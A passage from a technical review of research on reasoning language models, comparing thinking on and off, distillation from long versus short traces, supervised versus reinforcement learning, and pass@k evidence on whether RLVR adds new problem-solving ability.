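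The paper's most useful comparison for judging what reasoning training adds is with Qwen-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model with the same architecture. On the harder tests (both years of AIME, LiveCodeBench and the theorem-proving tests), the distilled model was well ahead of it even with the thinking block skipped. On AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, Qwen-32B-Instruct caught up as the number of attempts grew. The advantage that remained without thinking must come from the fine-tuning on R1's outputs, but this experiment doesn't show whether the style of those outputs or the mathematics in them was responsible.

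### Easy problems and hard ones

Ma and colleagues varied the token budget, whereas *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) varied problem difficulty under a generous limit of about 16,000 tokens. It used a simpler version of Ma and colleagues' method to turn thinking off, leaving the thinking block empty. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered each problem in MATH-500, which grades difficulty from level 1 to level 5, 16 times per setting. Accuracy was about the same in both settings at levels 1 to 3, and slightly higher without thinking at level 1. Thinking gave a clear benefit only on the hardest problems. Across levels 1 to 4, it raised the success rate on fewer than half of the problems.

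"Easy" depends on the model, however. Zhang and colleagues also ran the 1.5-billion-parameter version:

| Test | Accuracy, thinking on | Tokens | Accuracy, thinking off | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.0% | 978 | 69.8% | 280 |
| MATH-500 | 80.6% | 4,887 | 67.2% | 658 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.4% | 12,073 | 14.0% | 2,190 |

Without thinking, this model scores 9 points lower even on primary-school word problems. Thinking adds only about 700 tokens per problem there, while on AIME it adds nearly 10,000 and doubles the score.

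The main purpose of the study was to train a model to choose for itself. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a small bonus δ for skipping the thinking. Write *R* for the success rate on a given problem. Training then favours skipping only if

$$R_{\text{off}} + \delta > R_{\text{on}}$$

and if *R*<sub>off</sub> + δ also exceeds the original model's success rate. With δ = 0.05, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time without thinking and 93% with it is one to skip. A problem with rates of 40% and 70% is not. Since the untrained model never skips by itself, they forced half of the training samples to do so. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 53% less on average over the three tests and scored 2.4 points higher. It had also trained on 40,000 more mathematics problems, so better choices about when to think need not account for the whole gain.

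A comparison between separate models gave a similar result. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared R1-Distill-Qwen with Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, a non-reasoning model specialised in mathematics. On GSM-Plus, a set of primary-school problems, the non-reasoning model had the higher pass@3, at 84.3% against 79.4%. On AIME 2024 the reasoning model scored higher, at 46.0% against 22.7%, but used 14,195 tokens per problem against 1,057. Another reasoning model in the study, DeepScaleR-Preview, scored 85.4% on GSM-Plus, so reasoning models do not always do worse on easy problems.

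Thinking can also make a model perform substantially worse. Larni and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B on operations that are trivial for a program, such as counting the characters in a word. One task was to say whether a string reads the same backwards. They used 800 strings, half English words and half random letters, and put zero, one or four worked examples in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
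|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Both settings saw the same strings, so Larni and colleagues could examine just those on which they disagreed. With four examples, the strings that only the non-thinking setting got right outnumbered those that only the thinking setting got right by 27.5 to 1. Given the accuracies, that ratio is consistent with 55 strings against 2, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Nearly all of the loss came from the model rejecting real palindromes. It recognised 77% of palindromes with thinking on, compared with 91% with thinking off.

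Larni and colleagues suspect that the reasoning text interferes with a decision the model can already make directly. They did not test that explanation, and it does not obviously fit the first row, where thinking helps. The result also comes from only one model on one task. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with thinking on and off on the four tasks where models were already near the maximum.

### Puzzles of graded length

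Competition problems are a poor scale of difficulty. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, at equal token budgets. Pass@k was similar within each pair on MATH-500, but a gap appeared on AIME 2024 and widened on AIME 2025. The gap may have widened because the newer problems needed more reasoning or because fewer of them had leaked into the training data. Human contestants found the 2025 exams easier than the 2024 ones, which suggests leakage.

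So the Apple group turned to puzzles whose size it could set. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks. Models had up to 64,000 tokens. The group took 25 samples per puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

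Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes. On the smallest puzzles, the non-thinking model in each pair did as well or better, with far fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the thinking model scored higher. Beyond some size, both scored close to zero. Thinking models also wrote less as they approached that point, even though most of their token budget was unused. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help, and the models still failed at about the same size. Only the Claude pair compares the same model with thinking on and off, because R1 and V3 share a base model but went through different post-training.

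Critics replied within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the original study had marked models wrong on unsolvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same objection. The objection is correct, and the revised version of the Apple paper uses only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. But unsolvable puzzles do not explain the models' poor results, since most models already failed at three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

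Lawsen also objected that the largest puzzles exceeded the models' output limits. At about 10 tokens a move, 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, more than the models had. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped everything above 12 disks. But the failures begin at seven or eight disks, and a full solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and argues that models abandon long lists before reaching any limit, citing an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may happen in some cases, but it can't explain an illegal move. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

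Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of the list of 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in a small trial that Lawsen calls preliminary. This shows that the models know the method, but not that they can carry it out. The program is also a standard textbook exercise that a model could reproduce from memory.

Part of the collapse is simple arithmetic. Lawsen notes that if each step is right with probability *p*, a solution of *T* steps is right with probability *p*ᵀ. Here is what that implies for two imaginary models, one getting 99% of moves right and the other 99.9%:

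| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

The calculated gap is small on the smallest puzzles, very wide on mid-sized ones and almost gone on the largest. A modest, constant advantage in reliability would therefore produce most of the three-regime pattern, even if neither model's reasoning changed as the puzzles grew. Shojaee and colleagues argue that random slips are not the cause, because R1 still failed at eight disks when they set the temperature to zero. But that setting only removes the randomness in choosing tokens, and the model can still make mistakes. The arithmetic doesn't explain the non-thinking model's occasional lead on the smallest puzzles, the drop in thinking near the point of failure, or the results on River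 Crossing, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, dropped the assumption of a constant error rate. Their main task is to rearrange a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours, and the depth *d* of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. They model the chance of an error at step *d* as

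$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma \frac{d}{L}$$

where ε₀ is a starting error rate and γ/*L* is the amount by which it grows at each step. Adding up the errors gives an upper limit on the chance of a flawless solution:

$$P \le \exp\left(-d\,\epsilon_0 - \frac{\gamma d^2}{2L}\right)$$

For GPT-4o, with ε₀ = 0.02 and γ/*L* = 0.001, the limit is 78% at depth 10, passes 50% at about depth 22, and falls to 35% at depth 30. GPT-4o solved 78% of the problems at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30. This close match is less impressive than it looks, because the curve was fitted to these results.

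A model's horizon is the depth at which its accuracy falls below 50%. It was 31 for o3-mini, 29 for both o3 and DeepSeek-R1, 27 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22 for GPT-4o. Two large non-reasoning models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, reached 28. The reasoning models' lead over the best non-reasoning ones is therefore one to three steps. However, this compares different models, so it lacks the controls of switching thinking on and off in the same model. The horizon is also a rough measure. Llama-3.3-70B has a longer horizon than GPT-4o but solved fewer of the puzzles deeper than 20 swaps (24.6% against 28.3%).

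Asking for longer reasoning raised scores on those deeper puzzles by only about 1 point. Letting the models call an exact search program raised them from 17–42% to 76–94%. Guo, Wu and Yiu suggest that the model's attention to earlier states becomes diluted as the text grows, but their evidence is a correlation that could arise because both attention and accuracy change with depth.

They limit the claim to tasks in which a single wrong step ruins the result, and expect longer reasoning to keep helping with ordinary word problems. Exact bookkeeping over dozens of steps is a poor guide to general mathematical ability. Claude Opus 5, after all, got full marks on the 2026 IMO without tools.

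### What remains when thinking is off

Whether a reasoning model with thinking off is a fair substitute for a non-reasoning model depends partly on how much it still reasons. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined this in hybrid models by recording the length of their answers and counting words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which tend to mark a change of course.

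On AIME 2024, the hybrid model Qwen3-8B averaged 4,677 tokens with thinking off. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, averaged 1,729 and never used a reflective word. On one geometry problem, Qwen3-8B left its thinking block empty as instructed, wrote "Wait" mid-solution and got the wrong answer. With thinking on, the model solved it.

However, Qwen3-8B used only 24 of the reflective words across the whole AIME run with thinking off, compared with 23,222 with it on. The extra length is better evidence that something of the reasoning mode persists, but Qwen3 is also a newer generation with different pretraining, which might lengthen its solutions too.

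Wang and colleagues report more detail for the 4-billion-parameter models:

| Model, on AIME 2024 | Accuracy | Tokens | Reflective words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 23.3% | 12,506 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 68.0% | 16,466 | 98.35 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.3% | 9,932 | 2.06 |

The length in the second row is doubtful because the paper also reports averages of 4,636 and 5,022 tokens for the same model and setting. All three figures are still more than twice the average length for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

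The last row is the most surprising. After the hybrid models, Alibaba released separate Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3. The Instruct version is nominally non-reasoning and has no thinking block, but on AIME it writes nearly 10,000 tokens and scores almost as well as the hybrid with thinking on. When Wang and colleagues added the hybrid's "off" command to the prompt, the Instruct version still wrote 7,950 tokens and scored 56.7%. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, it averages only 445 tokens. It seems to reason at length when a problem requires it and to answer briefly otherwise.

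The size of the gap depends on which non-reasoning model is used for comparison. On AIME 2024, the gap between Qwen3-4B with thinking on and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is 61 points. It is 45 points when the comparison is Qwen3-4B with thinking off, and 5 points when it is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, although all three are labelled as non-reasoning.

The gap between thinking on and off also depends on how the developer trained the off setting. Wang and colleagues suspected that the two modes interfere because they share all their weights. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier text, and a feed-forward part, which processes it. Wang and colleagues made two copies of the feed-forward part, one for each mode, and used a command in the prompt to select which copy runs. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, they fine-tuned both this model and an ordinary one on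 the same 54,000 examples, half of them long reasoning traces and half direct answers.

With thinking on, the two models scored about the same on AIME 2024, 61.3% for the split design and 60.0% for the ordinary one. With thinking off, the split model scored 44.7% in 4,101 tokens, and the ordinary one scored 35.3% in 8,665. The measured benefit of thinking was therefore 17 points in the split model and 25 in the ordinary one. The difference comes from the ordinary model's weaker off mode, which makes thinking look more valuable than it is.

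### When thinking cannot be switched off

Some reasoning models offer no off setting at all, and evaluators then have to find a substitute. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, faced this in a study of four model families. The subject was human-like bias in 30 decision scenarios, not mathematics, but the problem of choosing a comparator is the same. Kraishan requested thinking limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and recorded what each model actually used:

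| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The token limit capped thinking only for Claude Haiku 4.5. For GPT-5.1, the service converted the limit into an effort level, and the three settings above zero all produced the same level. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Thinking still produced thinking when it was switched off, and R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% of its calls. Because raising the limit above zero barely changed the amount of thinking in three of the four models, plotting scores against the requested limits would not show the effect of more thinking. Kraishan used the recorded token counts instead and found no reliable fall in bias as thinking increased.

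Kraishan could run Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 without thinking, but had to substitute DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 Instruct for the other two models. Two of the four comparisons therefore also include any other differences between the paired models. Both substitutes also had some reasoning training. DeepSeek distilled V3 partly from an R1-type model, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct is the model that wrote nearly 10,000 tokens per AIME problem.

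A setting labelled "non-thinking" may also leave thinking on. Larni and colleagues list such a configuration for a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, but explain that the model still reasons and the software only stops recording the reasoning separately. On one task, picking the longest of several strings, the model scored 43.3% with four examples in that configuration and 99.8% in the normal one. A reader who took this for an on-off comparison would wrongly count the gap among the largest benefits of thinking in the study.

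## Experiments that train matched models with and without reasoning data

Switching off a model's thinking mode leaves the effects of reasoning training in its weights. A cleaner design trains two copies of the same base model on the same questions, one with short answers and the other with long reasoning traces, so that the copies differ only in the answers they were trained on.

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained matched models on a large scale in *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, using about 70,000 hours of computation on Nvidia H100 processors. The teacher, a large hybrid model called Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered 1.6 million questions twice, once with thinking on and once with it off. About 1.3 million of the questions covered general topics, including some mathematics and programming, and the other 300,000 covered only mathematics. The students were Qwen2.5 base models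 in five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each student was trained on one of the two sets of answers, in a single pass.

One question is how many integer solutions *xyz* = 2003 has. The teacher reached the right answer, 12, in 2,806 characters with thinking off and 26,747 with thinking on. The shorter response still includes step-by-step working, so the experiment compares short working with long working. None of its students learned to answer without working.

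### Results by size

Boizard and colleagues tested the students on twelve benchmarks and had another language model judge whether each final answer matched the key. On open-ended mathematics (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME), the 3-billion-parameter reasoning student, which had learned from long traces, did about as well as the 14-billion-parameter instruction-tuned student, averaging 55.4% compared with 53.6%.

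The benefit of reasoning data generally grew with model size. It was less consistent on general multiple-choice questions, where short answers remained competitive for student models under 1.5 billion parameters.

When trained on mathematics alone, the smallest student, with 0.5 billion parameters, did worse after learning from long traces than from short answers. Long traces gave an advantage in mathematics only at around 1.5 billion parameters. Outside mathematics, the advantage appeared at 7 billion for multiple-choice questions and 14 billion for open-ended ones. A 0.5-billion-parameter student that had already learned general reasoning got worse in every category when it was then trained on mathematical traces. Very small models seem to lack the capacity to learn long reasoning without losing other abilities.

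Although the students of each size started out identical, several things besides the style of the answers could have affected the gap between them:

- The reasoning students trained for longer. Each training step used a fixed number of tokens, so a single pass through longer answers meant several times as many updates.
- The training sets, as the paper defines them, include every answer the teacher gave. The teacher is probably right more often with thinking on, so the long traces may also have been more accurate.
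- The teacher had reasoning training, and some of its effects can persist with thinking off. Its short answers may therefore be better than those of an ordinary instruction-tuned model, which would narrow the gap.

Qwen students may also have seen some of the test problems during pretraining. Two students of the same size would have seen the same problems, so this can't by itself explain the gap between them. It could change the size of the gap, though, if one style of answer makes a memorised solution easier to recall. The revised version of the paper includes a replication with Google's Gemma-3 models.

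### The gain at equal compute

The teacher's reasoning traces were 5 to 20 times as long as its short answers, so a reasoning student takes more compute to train and run. A developer with a fixed budget could instead train a larger model on short answers.

To compare these options, Boizard and colleagues plotted accuracy against compute and looked for the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no other model in the comparison uses less compute and is at least as accurate. Instruction-tuned students were on or near it in most settings. When the plot showed the compute used to run the models, reasoning students reached the frontier on open-ended tasks from about 7 billion parameters, where accuracy was rising more slowly with size for instruction-tuned students.

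In one of the paper's examples, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned student roughly matches a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning student with 1.6 times less training compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and the larger student has about 4.7 times as many parameters, so the smaller one must have trained on about 7.5 times as many tokens. The comparison favours short answers even more on multiple-choice tasks, where a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned student matches a 3-billion-parameter reasoning student with a fifth of the compute.

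On open-ended tasks, a reasoning student uses about 7 times as much compute per answer as an instruction-tuned student of the same size. If the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned student uses 1 unit of compute per answer, the 14-billion-parameter one uses about 4.7 units and the 3-billion-parameter reasoning student uses 7. In the earlier comparison on open-ended mathematics, the small reasoning student scored 1.8 points higher than the larger instruction-tuned one, but by this estimate it uses about 50% more compute per answer. It would still suit someone whose hardware can't hold the larger model.

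The paper's statements about training compute are not fully consistent about whether reasoning students with 7 billion or more parameters reach the frontier. In the first version, students reached it when trained partly on long traces but never when trained only on them. That version also emphasized the gains more, and its abstract said that reasoning models often match or beat much larger instruction-tuned ones. The revised version, retitled *Scale or Reason?*, gives more weight to cost. Neither version includes results for students above 14 billion parameters, so the fitted curves beyond that size are extrapolations.

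Training on a mix of long and short answers is a possible compromise. Boizard and colleagues paired each question with either its long or its short answer and varied the share of long ones. When they shuffled the two kinds together and 25 to 50% were long, the student models did significantly better in mathematics than students trained only on short answers, and still answered concisely. Above 50%, the students abruptly switched to long reasoning.

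Accuracy varied a lot between mixtures, so in most of their remaining experiments the researchers trained the students on short answers first and then on long traces. Starting with short answers did not make the students more accurate than training on long traces alone. As the share of long traces grew, scores on open-ended mathematics kept rising, but scores on general multiple-choice questions levelled off once the share reached 25%.

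Incorrect traces were 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct ones. Boizard and colleagues tried to shorten outputs by stopping the model once its working got too long, but accuracy fell too much for this to be worthwhile. This is probably because hard problems lead to both longer working and more mistakes, and some of the long attempts succeed. Doubling the length limit to 32,768 tokens, twice what the students had seen in training, improved their scores on some of the mathematics tests.

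### Long and short versions of the same solution

A model that thinks at length may also find a different solution, so the two sets of answers in that experiment can differ in content as well as length. Rewriting existing traces to be shorter keeps the content more similar.

In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used s1.1, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on long reasoning answers to 1,000 mostly mathematical questions. They had GPT-4o shorten the answers to an average of 419 tokens and trained a second model, s1.1-short, on the shortened answers.

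| Model | MATH | Tokens per answer | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 82.7% | 496 | 50.0% | 443 |
| s1.1-short | 81.3% | 392 | 53.5% | 312 |
| s1.1 | 90.2% | 2,942 | 60.6% | 4,318 |

Training on the short answers did not improve mathematics scores, while training on long answers to the same questions raised them by 7.5 points. Ma and colleagues' experiment left open whether the style of the traces or the mathematics in them caused the gain. Here the style seems to matter more. However, GPT-4o may have dropped useful steps when it shortened the solutions, and the starting model had already been trained on many short answers.

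In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) made a broader comparison. Two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, each produced about 283,000 traces with correct answers. Two other models then shortened the traces to an average of between 9% and 21% of their original length. The students came from three model families and had 0.8 to 20 billion parameters.

Every student was most accurate after training on the original traces, with both teachers. With the Qwen teacher and full fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B scored 86.6% after training on the original traces and 83.4% or 81.7% after training on the shortened ones, depending on which model had shortened them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.5%, compared with 66.5% or 65.2%, so the benefit of long traces extends beyond Qwen students. But the tests included little mathematics and many medical questions, so these scores are weak evidence of the size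 of the effect on quantitative problems.

The shortened traces contained 12 to 30% as many training tokens as the originals, made training 2.0 to 7.6 times faster, and led students to reason in 3 to 19 times fewer tokens.

Griot and colleagues also cut off the original traces at the length of the shortened ones, so that both versions had the same number of training tokens. For the smallest student and for Llama, the truncated traces usually worked less well than summaries. Removing the reasoning altogether was even worse. It lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 86.2% to 78.1% under a lighter form of fine-tuning, and under full fine-tuning the student almost never stopped writing before the token limit.

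### Reasoning from a handful of examples

If style matters more than content, a few examples might be enough. After getting Qwen2.5-32B to reason at length with 20 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, Du and colleagues varied the training data to find out what made those traces work. These are the results on the same 256 competition problems:

| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B | Examples | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
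| QwQ traces with correct answers | 50 | 19.3% |
| QwQ traces with wrong answers | 50 | 21.2% |
| QwQ traces without "but wait" and similar phrases | 50 | 18.7% |
| Solutions from a non-reasoning model | 4,953 | 11.5% |
| The same solutions, edited to add checks | 4,953 | 12.4% |
| Solutions written by people | 50 | 4.5% |

For comparison, the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored 11.7%. With 256 problems, the standard error at these scores is about 2.5 points, so the differences between the first three rows may be due to chance.

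Traces that ended in a wrong answer worked as well as correct ones, so the student can't have been learning the solutions themselves. Du and colleagues think it picked up the structure of the reasoning. The result also makes it less likely that the long traces' greater accuracy explains much of the gap in Boizard and colleagues' experiment. Ten problems with five solutions each worked about as well as fifty problems with one.

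The researchers asked experienced competition problem solvers to write solutions that recorded their thinking in great detail. Over four versions, the solutions gained false starts, simplified cases and steps in the order of discovery, until they averaged about 3,200 tokens. Even at that length, the student trained on them did far worse than the one trained on QwQ's traces. Du and colleagues suspect that the human solutions varied too much in style for the model to learn a consistent pattern from so few examples.

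The training settings are another possible explanation. Du and colleagues tested several learning rates, which control how far each update changes the weights, on the 50 QwQ traces and used the best one for every other dataset. Even training on QwQ's traces gave scores of only 6.5% with a learning rate ten times higher and 8.5% with one ten times lower. The human solutions might have worked better with settings chosen for them, so this experiment does not establish that human-written reasoning is poor training data.

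### Reinforcement learning on the same problems

The student models in all of these experiments learned by imitation. Companies usually train their leading reasoning models with RLVR as well, so the gain in those models may not be the same size as the gain from distillation.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared training on another model's solutions with reinforcement learning. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Two copies learned from correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, one from solutions generated with thinking on and the other from solutions generated with it off. The third learned through reinforcement learning. They call the resulting models UniReason.

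| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Mathematics average | Non-reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.0 | 9.3 | 60.4 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| Short solutions | 16.0 | 13.0 | 77.2 | 22.7 | 32.3 | 29.0 |
| Long traces | 52.0 | 37.0 | 85.0 | 25.0 | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.7 | 38.0 | 87.8 | 33.8 | 53.8 | 53.2 |

Training on long traces gave higher scores than training on short solutions, by 17.5 points on average in mathematics and by 36 points on AIME 2024. The AIME gap is close to the 41-point gap between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on the same test, even though the models compared here shared the same base model, problems and teacher. A large gap on hard competition problems can evidently occur without a newer base model or better problems.

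The choice between imitation and reinforcement learning made much less difference in mathematics. Reinforcement learning was 4 points ahead on average, and more than half of that lead came from OlympiadBench. The model trained on long traces scored below the base model there, even though it solved half of AIME 2024. A problem with the scoring or answer format seems more likely than a real loss of ability.

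The two methods differed more outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on the non-reasoning tests, which covered conversation about a text, common sense about time, instruction following and detecting false statements. Both kinds of imitation lowered it. Reinforcement learning was also ahead of training on long traces on four other reasoning tests, in science, programming, planning and medicine. Its four scores average 51.0, compared with 45.3 for long traces, although the paper prints its average as 60.0.

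Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generalises well, while supervised training often makes a model forget general abilities. Some of that forgetting looks like a failure to answer in the expected form. On HaluEval, where the model must judge whether a text contains a hallucination, the score fell from 35.7% to 2.3% after training on long traces, whereas guessing between yes and no would give about 50%. The failure would still frustrate users, but a score near zero is poor evidence that the model has lost the underlying knowledge.

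The comparison also used a learning rate 50 times as high for supervised training as for reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that high learning rates often cause severe forgetting in supervised training, but that lower ones fail to reach the same performance on the target task, even with more passes through the data. A lower rate might therefore have preserved more of the general abilities but led to worse performance in mathematics.

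The amount of data also differed. Reinforcement learning used 16 attempts at each problem, or roughly 1.1 million over the whole run. Supervised training used one solution per problem and one and a half passes through the set, or about 70,000 examples.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether this imbalance mattered. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and evaluated it on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training with one correct solution per problem did about as well in mathematics but worse on the other tests.

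When they then increased the supervised model's training data to about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had generated, it came close to the reinforcement-trained model on the other tests. It matched that model once they also added about 98,000 incorrect attempts, which made the total number of solutions equal too. Incorrect attempts helped here, as they did for Du and colleagues, perhaps because many of their intermediate steps were sound.

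The source of the solutions also mattered. The best supervised model did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of its training solutions came from the model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and the other 10% came from Qwen3-14B. Supervised training could therefore pass the benefits of reinforcement learning to another copy of the model, but this recipe could not replace reinforcement learning.

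Two other papers also suggest that the training data explain much of the difference. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argued that supervised training can generalise as well as reinforcement learning when it has suitable data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reported that the fit between teacher and student matters. Training on traces from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a Qwen model, and that Qwen model beat the reinforcement-trained models on GPQA Diamond.

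Answer format may also account for some of the differences that Hou and colleagues measured. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%, well below the roughly 10% expected from guessing. The untrained base model scored 9.2%, and the reinforcement-trained model scored 45.7%. Some of the reinforcement-trained model's gain probably came from learning to state an answer that the scoring program could recognise.

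## Comparisons at equal numbers of attempts

In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on AIME 2024 from 13.0% to 55.7%. RLVR may produce such a gain by letting a model solve problems it could not solve before, or by making solutions that the base model already finds occasionally come up more often. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from a single-attempt score, so they give the base and trained models many attempts at each problem and compare pass@k.

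Suppose the base model solves a certain problem on 5% of its attempts and the trained model solves it on 80%. With 64 attempts, the base model solves it at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If a large gap at *k* = 1 disappears at *k* = 64, the training probably made existing solutions more frequent. Whether a solution already existed is a matter of degree, because a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. A "new" solution can only mean one that was too rare to turn up in the attempts sampled from the base model.

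Very large values of *k* also let models succeed by luck. Blind guessing among AIME's 1,000 possible answers succeeds at least once in 256 attempts with probability 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23%. The probability rises to about 64% for 1,024 attempts and over 99.9% for 8,192. Models don't guess blindly, but one whose wrong answers are widely scattered will hit the right number by accident more often than one that repeats the same mistake. RLVR usually makes answers less varied, so the base model tends to benefit more from luck on this kind of test.

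### The base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the current dispute. The researchers compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning alone. All the models got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could use up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. They made up to 128 attempts per problem on some tests and up to 1,024 on others.

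The trained models outscored the base models at *k* = 1 on all six mathematics tests, but the base models caught up, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts, and then went ahead. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which had stronger AIME results, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but also ended up behind.

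In a separate run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it along the way on 821 olympiad-style problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. The later steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The loss of coverage in this run therefore seems to come more from continued training than from RLVR itself. Five other training algorithms left pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%, about where it started.

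The base model also solved most of the problems that the trained model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Yue and colleagues checked whether luck could explain some of this. On GSM8K, they read every solution that reached the right answer on problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems whose answers the base model could guess without working them out, they found that the base model had valid reasoning for 5 of 6 hard problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, and GSM8K is an easy test.

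One of the two AIME solutions they print as examples of the base model's correct reasoning contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, when the sum is 2,024. It then calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805, when it is 905. Both figures are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and it still reaches the right answer, 73. If people looking for valid reasoning missed these errors, the hand checks may somewhat overcount correct reasoning.

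The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems. These results are harder to dismiss, because a program that passes every unit test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from R1's outputs, scored well above its base model at every *k*. Distillation can train a model on solutions it would hardly ever find itself, whereas RLVR trains it only on its own attempts. The finding therefore applies to the reinforcement-learning step, not to the distillation that many reasoning models also go through.

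### Getting the gain without the training

If RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, it should be possible to find those solutions in the base model or bring them out by other means. Several later studies have tried to do this.

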